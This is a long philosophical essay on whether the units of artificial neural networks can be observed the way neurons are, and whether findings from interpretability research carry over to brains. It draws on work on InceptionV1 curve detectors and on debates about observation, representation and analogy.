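# Whether the units of artificial neural networks can be observed as neurons are, and whether findings carry over between them

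## Units, neurons and the question

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from a very large number of small, similar elements called units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes on a single number. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, in many small steps, until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes down the rule by which the network recognises a face or continues a sentence, so its makers can inspect every number in it and still not understand how it produces its outputs. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out.

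Early theorists modelled the unit on the neuron, the nerve cell of an animal's brain, and standard accounts still make the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces units as "the analogs of neurons", joined by weights that model the effects of synapses, the contacts between one neuron and the next. Interpretability researchers often call units neurons, and they study them much as neuroscientists study neurons, by recording from them, silencing them and stimulating them. Can a researcher observe a unit in the same sense as a neuron? If so, can results about brains be taken to hold for networks, or results about networks for brains? Using the same name for both tends to make people assume the answers without considering the questions, so it helps to keep *neuron* for the cell and *unit* for the artificial element.

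### What a unit computes

The usual unit computes

a = f(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of input numbers, w is a list of weights, one for each input, and b is a single number, the bias. The dot means multiplying each input by its weight and adding the products. The designer chooses the activation function, f, in advance. A common choice, the rectifier, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output a is the unit's activation for that input.

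Suppose a unit has three inputs, weights (0.5, −1, 0.4) and a bias of −0.3. For the input (2, 1, 3), the weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 1.2 = 1.2. Adding the bias gives 0.9, which the rectifier leaves unchanged. If the middle input rises from 1 to 2, the weighted sum falls to 0.2, adding the bias gives −0.1, and the rectifier sets the activation to 0. *Neural network models and deep learning*, a primer for biologists by Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019), describes the weights as a reference pattern. Among inputs of the same overall strength, the one that matches the weights in shape produces the largest sum.

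In an image network, the first units take their inputs from the pixels, and each later layer takes its inputs from the layers before it. Many such networks are convolutional, meaning the same weights apply at every position in the picture, so a unit that responds to a curve in the top left corner has identical copies everywhere else. Much of the early interpretability work relied on InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. Researchers refer to its units by layer and number. Unit 4c:447, for example, responds to cars.

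A transformer, the design behind current language models, handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer updates in turn. Attention layers move information from one token to another. The units are in the other layers, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each unit computes its activation from the current list, multiplies its list of output weights by that activation and adds the result to the stream. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, count 98,304 such units in one copy of GPT2-medium, a small model by present standards. The units' f is GELU, a smoothed rectifier, which would turn the example's 0.9 and −0.1 into about 0.73 and −0.05.

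More recent open models, including Llama, Gemma and OLMo, depart from the simple formula by using gated units, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. A gated unit has two lists of input weights, one for a gate value and the other for a plain weighted sum. Its activation is the gate value, after smoothing, times the sum. If the gate value is 0.9, a sum of 2 gives an activation of about 1.3, while a sum of −2 gives about −1.3 and makes the unit subtract from the stream what it would otherwise have added.

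This affects which value a researcher records. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls the products "neurons", which is a reasonable convention, but the gate value and the sum can be recorded just as easily. The sign of a unit's activation is also partly a convention, unlike the sign of a neuron's spike count. Gerstner and Schütze note that flipping the signs of a unit's plain input weights and output weights together leaves its behaviour unchanged. Every activation of that unit then changes sign, but the network does exactly the same thing.

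### What a neuron is

A neuron is a living cell that keeps a voltage across its membrane. Signals arrive at synapses on its dendrites, which are branching input fibres, and raise or lower that voltage. When the voltage passes a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a pulse lasting a millisecond or so that travels along a fibre called the axon to other cells. Neuroscientists record this activity with an electrode, a fine conductor placed inside or beside the cell, or by imaging, often with a protein that glows more brightly as calcium enters an active cell. An electrode in the tissue may pick up several cells at once, whose spikes the researcher then has to sort. A unit resembles a neuron in outline, since both have many inputs, one output and a nonlinear step between them. But an activation has no duration or pulse. Its nearest counterpart is a firing rate, although the activations of many language-model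 units can be negative and a firing rate cannot.

The outline leaves out a good deal. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) mentions the rich chemical exchanges of real neurons, their distinct functional parts, the other cell types around them and the physical constraints on all of these. Kriegeskorte and Golan add that units in most networks can excite one target and inhibit another, which violates Dale's law that a neuron has the same chemical action at all its synapses. *The many faces of deep learning* (2019) notes that units have no metabolism to maintain and no need to stay alive.

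Artificial and biological neurons may still have similar functions. Brinz (2024), in *Are Artificial Neurons Neurons?*, considers two philosophical theories of biological function. One defines a part's function as its causal contribution to the larger system, and the other as the effect for which selection preserved the part. He concludes that artificial neurons lack the form of biological neurons, but that certain types, especially those in neural circuits, are functional analogues. This conclusion concerns what those artificial neurons do, not whether they can be observed.

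### Why a network is easier to study

Units in an artificial network are far easier to observe than neurons. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, explains why in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay in which he first says that he knows little neuroscience. A neuroscientist can record from a limited number of neurons, with limited choice over which ones, for a limited number of stimuli. A network researcher can record the response of every unit to millions of images. The recording adds no noise, and the units do not fatigue as synapses do. If the first recording missed something, the researcher can return to the same units, which have not changed.

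An artificial network's connections are also easier to observe than a brain's, because every weight is stored in a file. Neuroscientists have spent years trying to map which neurons connect to which. According to Eyewire, a project that maps neurons, this requires removing a piece of brain from an animal, staining it and putting it under an electron microscope, because no microscope can image a living brain at anything near that resolution. Olah points out that even a complete map would not show how strong the connections are, or whether they excite or inhibit.

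His other advantages are repeated less often. Convolutional networks reuse their weights across the image, so they have few distinct units. Early vision in InceptionV1 has roughly 1,000, on a generous definition, compared with about 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex. Researchers can easily silence a unit, fix its activation or edit a single weight. They can also synthesise an image that activates a particular unit by starting from random noise and altering it step by step. Neuroscientists soon lose an interesting neuron after finding it, but any laboratory can download InceptionV1 and study the same unit, such as 4c:447.

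Gurnee and colleagues cite Olah's essay when they call networks "fully observable", and add that networks are mostly deterministic and can be described completely in mathematical terms. This seems right as a claim about access, at least for people who hold the weights. But it doesn't show that units are like neurons, and if anything it counts against the likeness. Networks are convenient to study because they have exact copies of units across the visual field, connections that never fatigue, and units that stay the same for years, and each of these is also a difference from a brain. Some of these differences may be harmless for a given purpose. Olah argues that his job is easier than a neuroscientist's, which is a weaker claim than that they both study the same kind of thing.

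Interpretability researchers nevertheless borrowed openly from the methods of neuroscience. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed an approach "inspired by neuroscience or cellular biology", which would treat individual units, and even individual weights, as worth thousands of hours of study. To show that certain units in InceptionV1 respond to curves, they found the photographs that activated each unit most, tested it with artificial curves and measured how its response fell as they rotated the curve. They describe these as classic methods of visual neuroscience, and they thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about their failure to use tuning curves, which plot response against a property of the stimulus. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on the exchange of ideas between the two fields, calls the connection explicit and likens the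 programme to connectomics, the mapping of a brain's connections.

In 2026 Olah put the case to neuroscientists in a keynote at the Cosyne conference. An attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), paraphrases part of his reasoning as "Brains have neurons, and so do LLMs" (large language models). In this paraphrase, he also argued that LLMs are easier to study than brains, so people who cannot work out the models probably cannot work out the brain. The attendee agreed with both points but still held that networks differ from the brain in some fundamental ways.

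### Three questions inside one claim

Those two judgements are compatible because the claim of parity combines three questions: whether a researcher can read a unit's activity, whether they can tell what the unit does in the network or what it represents, and whether its likeness to a neuron justifies carrying a finding over.

Anyone with the network's weights can read a unit's exact activity by running the program once. Philosophers of science disagree about what counts as observation, so it remains open whether printing a number from a computation amounts to observing an entity.

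Role and content are harder to establish, as Olah explains in his essay. If a unit becomes active whenever a photograph contains a dog's head, it may be responding to the whole head, to only an ear, an eye or fur that parts in a certain way, or to something that merely tends to accompany dogs. The same record of activations fits all of these explanations. Olah's remedy is the synthesised images, since whatever appears in them is there because it raised the activation. A complete head suggests that the unit responds to the whole head, while a lone eye suggests that it responds to the eye. He adds a caveat about the constraints that researchers impose to make such images legible. The remedy therefore requires an experiment and an interpretation as well as the recording.

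Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle*, the item inside a system that does the representing, from the *content*, which is what it represents. For the dog unit, the candidate vehicle is the activation, and the candidate content is the dog's head, ear or fur. A researcher can measure the activation exactly and still be wrong about what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay addressed to interpretability researchers, traces much confusion to the word "feature", which is used for both vehicle and content. *Zoom In* describes features as connected by weights, which places them inside the network, but elsewhere describes units that recognise dog-related features such as heads, which places them in the picture.

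The distinction also shows what evidence is missing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a vehicle as something whose function is to encode content and so to drive appropriate behaviour. A unit whose activity tracks the presence of dogs but has no effect on anything downstream would not qualify. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between information that a researcher can decode from a system and information that the system uses. It also distinguishes between showing that a part matters and showing what it does. Neuroscience has no settled definition of representation to borrow. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) observes that neuroscientists use the word "representation" broadly and without controversy, while philosophers of mind dispute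 it heatedly.

### Carrying over methods and carrying over findings

Two different things can pass between the fields, and the first is methods. Olah and colleagues borrow a method from neuroscience when they plot a unit's response against the angle of a curve, and *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues for trying neuroscientists' own analyses on networks. A method can transfer without much likeness between units and neurons, and researchers find out whether it works on networks by trying it there. Borrowed methods can still disappoint, and The Transmitter's essay warns that explanation in machine learning runs into the same difficulties as explanation in neuroscience, because these tools do not easily explain complex systems of either kind.

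Researchers can also transfer findings from one system to the other. InceptionV1 contains units that respond to fine, busy texture on one side of a boundary and smooth texture on the other. Olah and colleagues, who had not expected these units, named them high-low frequency detectors. Concluding from this that the visual cortex has similar neurons would be transferring a finding. Even careful study of InceptionV1 alone cannot establish that conclusion, because the cortex is a different system, made of different material and shaped by evolution under different pressures. Likewise, a fact about the cortex does not establish that the same is true of a language model.

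Olah and colleagues did not draw that conclusion. They reported that some neuroscientists had suggested these detectors as candidates for a prediction, meaning a feature that researchers find in a network first and then look for in an animal. Hu and colleagues state the general rule that a mechanism found in a model is at first only a source of hypotheses about the world outside it. Under that rule, a neuroscientist can use the network to decide where to record in the animal, and the recording then provides the evidence. Anyone who wants to skip the recording has to argue that the two systems are alike in the respects on which the finding depends, and using the same name for their parts does not show that they are.

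## What counts as observing a neuron or a unit

Philosophers of science disagree about what counts as observation. Some count only what people perceive with their own senses. Others include what people see through microscopes, and scientists often say they observe things they infer from instrument readings and a good deal of theory. A neuron is observable under some of these definitions but not others, so anyone who compares units with neurons has to say which one they are using.

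### Standards, from strict to relaxed

Bas van Fraassen's book *The Scientific Image* (1980) sets the strictest of the well-known standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he counts a thing as observable if people would perceive it without instruments, were it present to them in the right circumstances. The moons of Jupiter are observable because a traveller who got close enough would see them, but cells are not, because someone at a microscope sees an image, which one person may take for a picture of a cell while another withholds judgement. Van Fraassen holds that science aims at the truth about observable things only, so a scientist can accept a theory about cells and use it every day while staying agnostic about whether cells exist.

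Paul Teller extends observation to what people see through an optical microscope. He argues that many instruments produce images that take some interpreting, but people looking through an optical microscope take themselves to see the specimen itself. Van Fraassen replied by comparing reflections with rainbows. A person who sees a tree reflected in a lake can also look at the tree, and can check that the tree, reflection and viewpoint stand in the right geometrical relation. A rainbow fails this check because it appears in different places in photographs taken from different spots, so there is no object where it seems to be. Nobody can make the check for a paramecium, because nobody can see one without a microscope, and van Fraassen thinks it reasonable to treat the microscope's image like the rainbow.

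Alspector-Kelly objects that the science of microscopes shows that their images are reliable, just as the science of vision shows what the naked eye can do. Kusch replies on van Fraassen's behalf that using a microscope requires a theory of the instrument in addition to the theory of the eye that naked-eye observation requires, and a cautious person may prefer to rely on one theory rather than two.

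The most relaxed standard would let us observe things with instruments whose output has no meaning without theory. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, mentions the chlorine tanks that physicists use to detect neutrinos from the sun. Most philosophers deny that the physicists observe the neutrinos; they observe data and infer the neutrinos from it. Similarly, someone who sees puddles has detected rain but has not observed it.

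Theory can enter an observation through the instrument, through the concepts the observer applies, or through the choice of what to record. Theory that enters through the instrument is often harmless. Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, point out that researchers relied on Ohm's law to develop instruments sensitive enough to record the voltage changes across a single nerve fibre when it fires. But physicists had established Ohm's law independently of neuroscience, so researchers could use it without prejudging anything about nerves. Theory that enters through concepts is more troublesome, because it may be the very theory in dispute.

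### The theory in the word "neuron"

Near the end of the nineteenth century, the Spanish histologist Santiago Ramón y Cajal argued that nervous tissue consists of separate cells (neurons), while his Italian rival Camillo Golgi held that it forms one continuous network. They disagreed even though both were experts in examining tissue. Thomson and Piccinini say that settling the dispute in Cajal's favour took reliable stains, electron microscopes and other techniques, and that scientists could confirm those techniques were reliable without first taking a side.

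Cajal's view became known as the neuron doctrine, but McGuire (2025), in *Thinking About Neuron Doctrines*, shows that the name now covers several claims. Cajal's claim was mainly about structure, while later versions are about function, and some of them make the neuron the brain's unit of computation. One version, which the philosopher Rosa Cao states to criticise it, holds that the activity of neurons is the only thing in the brain that matters to behaviour and mental states. Some versions concern perception and thought, and others concern much simpler functions.

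McGuire also separates two meanings of the claim that neurons are fundamental. It can mean that neurons play the most important causal role, or that neuroscientists should organise their research around neurons. Evidence has built up against the causal claim. Astrocytes, which are brain cells but not neurons, can release chemical messengers into synapses and take them up again, and may contribute more to information processing than neuroscientists used to think. Other work suggests that whole populations of neurons matter more than single ones. A neuroscientist could accept all of this and still find it most productive to study neurons.

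Staining and electron microscopy established that neurons are separate cells, which hardly anyone now doubts, but not that neurons are the parts the brain computes with. The word "neuron" tends to suggest both. The research policy is also an example of theory influencing observation through the choice of what to record. A laboratory that places its electrodes to pick up spikes will learn a lot about neurons and very little about astrocytes.

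### Have neuroscientists observed representations?

Thomson and Piccinini argue that neural representations are as real as neurons, because neuroscientists now routinely observe and manipulate them in the laboratory. Philosophers have usually treated representations as theoretical posits, to be believed in only if a good theory needs them.

They set three criteria for a sensory representation. The signal must carry information about something outside the system, meaning that its occurrence makes some state of the world more probable. A range of similar signals must map systematically onto a range of similar states. And the system must use the signals to guide behaviour. For a motor representation, the signal must correlate with a future state, there must be a similar mapping, and the signal must cause the movements that bring the state about. These criteria are based on teleosemantics, a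 theory of content that ties what a signal represents to the function of the system that produces it. The theory allows for error. If a signal has the function of tracking a small dark spot moving to the left, and the spot is moving upward, the animal has misrepresented it.

One of Thomson and Piccinini's examples is the retinal ganglion cell, a neuron in the eye. Some of these neurons fire when something crosses the visual field from left to right. An experimenter can check the first two criteria by varying the direction of movement while recording the spikes. The third requires interfering with the system. For this, Thomson and Piccinini cite experiments in which researchers electrically stimulated clusters of neurons selective for one direction of motion in monkeys, and the monkeys then moved their eyes in that direction more often. This is an argument from manipulation, which has to be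 judged separately.

Drayson replies that the argument requires a sense of "observation" loose enough for neuroscientists to have observed representations, but strict enough for their observations to provide a reason for belief that does not come from theory. She argues that no sense of the word meets both requirements.

Much of the evidence for maps in the human cortex comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner registers changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer the activity of neurons. This detection relies on theory, much as the detection of neutrinos does. Researchers subtract the results for one task from those for another, relying on assumptions about how the brain divides up its work, and then average many scans. The colours in the finished picture show how likely activity is, not how strong it is.

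Recording from single cells avoids these problems. A microelectrode measures the change in voltage when one neuron fires, and Drayson allows that this might count as observing neural activity. But not all neural activity represents something. Thomson and Piccinini decide which activity does by applying their criteria, which are a theory of representation. The researcher observes a voltage and its correlation with a stimulus or a movement, and has to infer that the voltage is a representation.

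Thomson and Piccinini could say that by observation they mean only this kind of inference. Drayson answers that representations would then still be theoretical posits, which scientific realists already accepted because they believe in whatever the best-supported theories require. (Piccinini told her that he is a scientific realist.) She also notes that Thomson and Piccinini themselves write that experiments let researchers "infer" that working memory is representational. She claims only that the case for representations still rests on theory, which does not mean they are unreal.

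The objection seems right, but it cannot rule out every observation that relies on a concept. Otherwise nobody would have observed neurons either, since recognising a stained shape as a cell requires the concept of a cell. The techniques that settled the dispute between Golgi and Cajal, however, did not presuppose the answer. Recording with an electrode also does not presuppose an answer about whether neurons represent anything, but the criteria for identifying representations do. A sceptic can accept every recording from the retina and still deny that the firing has any content.

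Researchers can agree that a brain region represents something but disagree about what it represents. Poldrack recounts a long argument over a region on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. In 1997 Kanwisher and colleagues named it the fusiform face area. Gauthier and colleagues then found that it also responded when car experts looked at cars and bird-watchers looked at birds. They proposed that it handles expert recognition of any kind, and the region acquired the rival name "flexible fusiform area". Since nearly everyone is an expert on faces, a strong response to faces fits both accounts.

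Facchin (2024), in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, raises a different objection: a single neuron's response does not have the parts it would need to be a structural representation. Structural representations represent things by resembling them, as a map does. The parts of a map have to correspond one to one with places, and the relations between the parts have to mirror the relations between the places. A neuron's response to a tilted bar could be divided into spikes, or into fractions of a firing rate, but no neuroscientist claims that the first spike stands for the left end of the bar.

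Groups of neurons have parts, the individual neurons, but each neuron responds to many things. Neurons in MT, a motion-sensitive area of the visual cortex, respond to a stimulus's direction of movement, speed, size and position, and to the difference between the two eyes' images of it. Place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location, also respond to odours and touch. Facchin concludes that there is no one-to-one correspondence between neurons and what they respond to.

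Facchin also doubts that the layout of cortical maps guides behaviour. He describes an experiment in which Hartmann and colleagues (2016) gave rats infrared sensors wired to the region of cortex that maps the surface of the body. In some rats the wiring matched the map, so that the front sensor might connect to the area for the head, and in others it did not. All the rats learned to tell infrared lights apart with a high success rate. Facchin infers that the layout plays no representational role, though he notes that the experiment changed the neurons' inputs as well as the layout. The rats whose wiring matched the map also learned faster, so the layout may play a representational role after all.

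It is unclear how much of this applies to Thomson and Piccinini. Facchin classes their 2018 paper as an account that does not centre on structural representations. Their second criterion requires a mapping across a range of signals, so a single response would not need parts. In a later blog post, *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, Piccinini repeats that researchers can observe neural representations and now calls them structural. But he defines structural representations more loosely than Facchin does, as internal states that vary with their targets, have causal connections with them, can occur in their absence and can guide behaviour. He does not require a one-to-one mapping of parts. A researcher using Piccinini's definition could therefore find structural representations in the same recordings in which Facchin finds none, which supports Drayson's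 view that such findings depend largely on the theory.

### Reading a unit's activation

All of these arguments concern nervous systems, and Drayson explicitly sets artificial systems aside. Poldrack, however, writes of representations "observed in both natural and artificial neural networks", and describes the search for images that strongly activate a unit as an in silico version of what neuroscientists do with electrodes. Hardcastle (2017), in *Neuron doctrine*, says that most research on neural networks also rests on the neuron doctrine, because it assumes that discrete units with highly specific connections produce complex behaviour in both biological and artificial systems.

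Poldrack's claim is about representations and Hardcastle's is about how behaviour arises. Neither says that a unit is an observable entity in the sense that a neuron is, but the argument for that claim is easy to make. Neuroscientists count as observing a neuron's activity when they record it with an electrode. Researchers can read a unit's activity more accurately than any electrode could record a neuron's. So units must be at least as observable as neurons.

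Whether reading an activation counts as observing a unit depends on how the reading is made. When a program runs a network on a photograph, it computes each unit's activation, holds the number in memory and uses it to compute the next layer. The researcher adds a line of code that copies the number out, and so gets the same number that the program uses. An electrode responds to a cell that would behave the same way without it, but the electrode's readings include noise and perhaps the spikes of neighbouring cells.

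A person can also calculate a unit's activation by hand, without running the program. This is easy for a small unit, such as the three-input example that came to 0.9, and possible in principle for every unit in a large network, although the arithmetic would take longer than a lifetime. Someone who does this has calculated the activation without observing anything. Nobody can calculate a neuron's next spike this way, because there is no stored formula and list of weights from which it follows.

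This suggests that "unit" has two meanings, and whether a unit can be observed depends on which is meant. In the first, a unit is a variable in a mathematical function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that abstract objects are unobservable if anything is, and a variable is abstract, so nobody observes a unit in this sense by any of the standards. That does not make its value doubtful. Van Fraassen's agnostic can reasonably wonder whether there is a cell behind the image in the microscope, and a similar agnostic might wonder whether numbers exist, but would have no reason to wonder whether the answer to the sum is 0.9.

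"Unit" can also mean something that happens in a particular computer during a particular run. Its value is then a physical state of the memory, which no one can see with the naked eye but which electronic circuits turn into digits on a screen. Reading those digits relies on a theory of how computers work. Engineers established that theory independently of interpretability research, just as physicists established Ohm's law independently of neuroscience. So a philosopher who accepts that researchers can observe a neuron's activity with an electrode should probably accept that they can observe a running network's activity by reading the memory. Neither counts as observation by van Fraassen's standard.

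Still, a unit is physically unlike a neuron. A program may keep a unit's activation in one part of memory during one run and in another part during the next. It often processes many photographs together, so one unit has many activations at once. Another laboratory's copy of the network runs on a different machine. A neuron is a single cell, enclosed by a membrane, that existed before anyone had a theory about it. Golgi and Cajal disagreed about where one nerve cell ends and the next begins, and later researchers could find out. Researchers could not have that disagreement about units, because the program defines where each one begins and ends.

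Ian Hacking imagines a machine that prints grids of the same shape at smaller and smaller sizes, until they are too small to see. Under a microscope the tiny grids have the right shape, and Hacking says he can trust what he sees because "we made the grid to be just that way". Van Fraassen objects that this assumes the machine succeeded in making the grid, which is the point at issue. Units are manufactured too, and the same objection applies to some extent, since a faulty chip or a mistake in the code could produce a number that does not follow from the formula. But a unit's value can also be checked by redoing the arithmetic, while Hacking can check his invisible grids only with more instruments.

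Researchers can learn something new by looking up an activation. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025) explains that developers design the training process, but the network's capabilities are learned. Olah and colleagues could therefore find units they had not expected in InceptionV1, the high-low frequency detectors, even though every number in the network was available to them.

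So the parity claim holds for access, at least if recording with an electrode counts as observation, and researchers' access to units is if anything better. Thomson and Piccinini wanted observation to give a reason to believe that representations exist, but no one needs such a reason for units, since programmers put them there. The uncertainty about units is more like the one in later versions of the neuron doctrine than the dispute between Golgi and Cajal. A unit may be a separate item in the program without being the network's basic functional part. Researchers who record units because the program lists them are following a policy much like the one McGuire describes for neurons. It may be a good policy, but the exactness of the readings is not evidence that it is.

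### Whether the content can be observed too

Davies and Khakzar (2024) observe in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that people know a network's computations and learned parameters but cannot read off the knowledge that the weights encode or the functions they perform. Drayson's argument about the electrode explains why better readings would not help. Even with a perfect electrode, free of noise and of signals from neighbouring cells, neuroscientists would need a theory of representation to work out what the voltage represents. Interpretability researchers already have the equivalent of that electrode, and they also need a theory.

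By Thomson and Piccinini's criteria, a unit can carry information about something without representing it. Suppose that a unit is active on 500 photographs out of 10,000. Dogs appear in 500 of the 10,000 and in 400 of those that activate the unit, so its activity raises the probability of a dog from 5% to 80% and carries information about dogs. Fur appears in 1,500 of the 10,000 and in 490 of those that activate the unit, so its activity raises the probability of fur from 15% to 98% and carries information about fur too. Even if these figures are exact, they do not settle whether the unit represents dogs, fur or neither. On Thomson and Piccinini's theory, that depends on what the system produces the signal for and whether it uses the signal to guide what it does.

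Poldrack thinks artificial networks have an advantage here, because people know what they trained the network to do. He considers an image of a panda, altered in ways no person would notice, that makes a network answer "gibbon". A philosopher might ask whether the network's "gibbon" state means "gibbon, or a panda altered in this way", in which case the network has made no mistake. Poldrack replies that people trained the network to classify objects correctly, so its answer is an error.

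This is a good reply about the network's final answer, and neuroscientists have nothing so explicit, since nobody wrote down an objective for the brain. It helps much less with a unit in the middle of the network, because the objective scores only the final answer. A unit that responds to fur might improve that score as much as one that responds to dogs. Poldrack himself says that labels such as "floppy ears" fail to capture what these units do, which ultimately depends on the numerical values of the network's parameters. A researcher can read all of those values in the file but, like a neuroscientist, still needs a theory of content to work out what the unit represents.

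## What would justify carrying a finding from one to the other

If researchers can observe units at least as well as neurons, it may seem natural for each field to use the other's results. Written out, the reasoning would be:

1. Researchers can observe neurons, and they can observe units.
2. They have found that certain units have a property F.
3. Therefore certain neurons have F.

Even if units can be observed as neurons are, that does not justify carrying findings over in either direction, because two things can be equally observable without sharing any property relevant to the finding. Rivers and road traffic are both easy to observe, and engineers measure the flow of both, but the discovery that a river carries more silt in spring is not evidence about traffic.

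The argument also needs the premise that units and neurons are alike in whatever respects F depends on. Observing and comparing the two systems can help researchers test this premise. But the fact that both can be observed doesn't support it, because the premise is about how networks and brains work, not what researchers can do. Researchers also have to defend the premise separately for each finding, since units and neurons may be alike in the respects that matter for one property but not in those that matter for another.

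### What kind of likeness is needed

Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) gives the standard philosophical account of such comparisons. One of its examples compares a gas to a collection of billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the properties physicists know molecules and balls share, such as moving and colliding. The negative analogy consists of those they know only one of the two has, such as the balls' colours. The neutral analogy consists of the properties they have not yet sorted into either group. These make the comparison useful, because finding out whether molecules share them may reveal something new about gases.

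Counting the similarities between two things does not show whether to expect them to share a property not yet known to be shared. Hesse also required that the properties be causally connected in the model, and that the known differences not include the essential causes. The Earth and the Moon are both round, solid bodies at about the same distance from the Sun. But the Moon has almost no air, and this difference outweighs the similarities when predicting whether it has life, because life on Earth depends on air and water.

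The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, which respond where busy texture meets smooth, can serve as a test case. The finding would carry over if the visual cortex has neurons that do the same. The positive analogy includes the processing of images in stages, with early stages that respond to small patches of the image and include elements tuned to edges at particular angles. The negative analogy includes the network's exact copies of each unit across the image, its lack of spikes and its training on labelled photographs. Until someone looks in the cortex, the existence of such neurons belongs to the neutral analogy.

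Whether to expect these detectors in animals depends on why the network has them. Olah and colleagues suggested that they help to find the boundaries of objects, especially when the background is out of focus. Animals need to do this too, and an eye, like a camera, focuses at one distance at a time. If this explanation is right, the relevant causes are probably in the positive analogy, so the prediction is reasonable. But the network learned from photographs, and photographers often blur backgrounds on purpose. If the detectors develop only when blur is as common as it is in photographs, an animal may have no use for them. A researcher could investigate this by training the same kind of network on images that are sharp throughout.

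One part of a finding can carry over when another does not. The high-low frequency detectors have identical copies at every position only because the network reuses its weights. Nothing in the cortex forces neurons to be identical, so that part of the finding should not carry over even if the cortex has such detectors. Likewise, findings about brains can fail to carry over to networks. Neurons often respond less to a stimulus they have just received, partly because their synapses temporarily weaken, but a trained unit in InceptionV1 gives the same activation every time the network processes the same image.

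### Whether units correspond to anything

Green argues in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* that units do not correspond to anything in the minds that networks are supposed to explain. The connectionist models of the time were networks of dozens or hundreds of units, which psychologists offered as theories of abilities such as memory or grammar. In older theories, each unobservable part had a specific job. Mendel could not observe genes, but every gene in his theory was responsible for a trait. One computer model of grammar had a rule for attaching nouns to noun phrases, and without that rule its sentences would have been ungrammatical. But a connectionist asked why a network includes unit 123 would probably have to answer "No reason in particular", because the network would do about as well without it.

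Suppose a network with 326 units correctly predicts how people perform some mental task. Green thinks it would be ridiculous to conclude that exactly 326 units govern the task in the mind, since 325 or 350 might have worked equally well. He also imagines a historian who simulates political revolutions with a network that has 72 units between its inputs and outputs. The simulation works well, but the historian cannot say what any of the 72 units stands for, and so has learned very little about revolutions.

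One way to justify carrying a finding over is to claim that units correspond to neurons. Green notes that connectionists were rightly wary of this claim. In 1986 Crick and Asanuma listed five properties that units typically have and neurons rarely or never have, as well as two properties of neurons that units rarely have. Green concludes that connectionists who want to treat their networks as literal models of the brain should use only units, connections and learning rules that follow principles known to be true of neurons.

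This standard seems too strict, because every model has features that its makers do not mean to attribute to the thing modelled. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues point out in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that no one claims a layer of a deep neural network (DNN) has as many units as the matching part of the visual system has neurons. A modeller might claim that the network's layers correspond to successive visual areas without claiming that the brain lacks feedback connections or learns as the network does. The number 326 would then not count against the model.

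Green expected such a reply and objected that a theory becomes less significant when its supporters protect its details from refutation. But a modeller can give up the number of units and still make a claim that could turn out false. Colaço and colleagues cite Sexton and Love (2022), who fed brain activity from different visual areas into a network to see how it affected the network's categorisation of images. If early areas corresponded to early layers, activity from early areas should have worked best there. But even activity from early areas reproduced the network's performance only when fed into a high layer. This counts against the claim that successive layers respond as successive areas do.

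Green also says that a simulation increases knowledge only if someone can interpret its internal activity. Interpretability researchers have since interpreted some units. A curve detector has a function in InceptionV1, much as the noun rule does in the grammar model, so "no reason in particular" is no longer a fair answer for every unit. But learning what a unit does in a network that classifies photographs does not show that anything in a brain does the same, so anyone who wants to transfer the finding still has to show the correspondence Green demands.

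### Differences between units and neurons

A difference between units and neurons prevents a finding from carrying over only if the finding depends on that difference. It's still useful to know how large the differences are and whether they are shrinking as networks improve.

Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, argue that the differences between artificial networks and brains are mostly not shrinking, because engineers adopt what works whether or not it resembles a brain. In 1998 O'Reilly proposed six minimum principles for a biologically inspired network, and networks at that time met two of them. Fishman and Hancox-Li judge that by 2022 networks had made little progress on the other four, which include competition that limits how many units are active at once, activity that flows in both directions, and learning that uses only local information. Networks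 learn by backpropagation, which uses the error in the final output to calculate a change to every weight. An alternative from the 1980s, the Boltzmann machine, adjusted each connection using only local activity, as the cortex seems to, but engineers widely adopted backpropagation because it was much more efficient.

Fishman and Hancox-Li also describe a difference in the basic formula. Leaving out the bias, a unit computes

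f(Σ wᵢxᵢ)

A neuron's dendrites transform the inputs before the cell combines them, which gives something more like

f(Σ wᵢgᵢ(xᵢ))

where each gᵢ is another nonlinear function. Suppose there are two inputs, both with a weight of 1. A unit cannot distinguish the inputs (2, 2) from (4, 0), because both add up to 4. If each g squares its input, the sums are 8 and 16, and the cell can tell them apart. Programmers could often add this step by changing a single line of code, but few do, because biological realism is not their main aim.

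A network can make up for the missing step by using more units, since an earlier layer can compute the gs. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex. The networks predicted the simulated neuron's output, millisecond by millisecond, from the spikes arriving at its synapses. Accurate predictions required five to eight layers, but one hidden layer was enough when the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the simulation.

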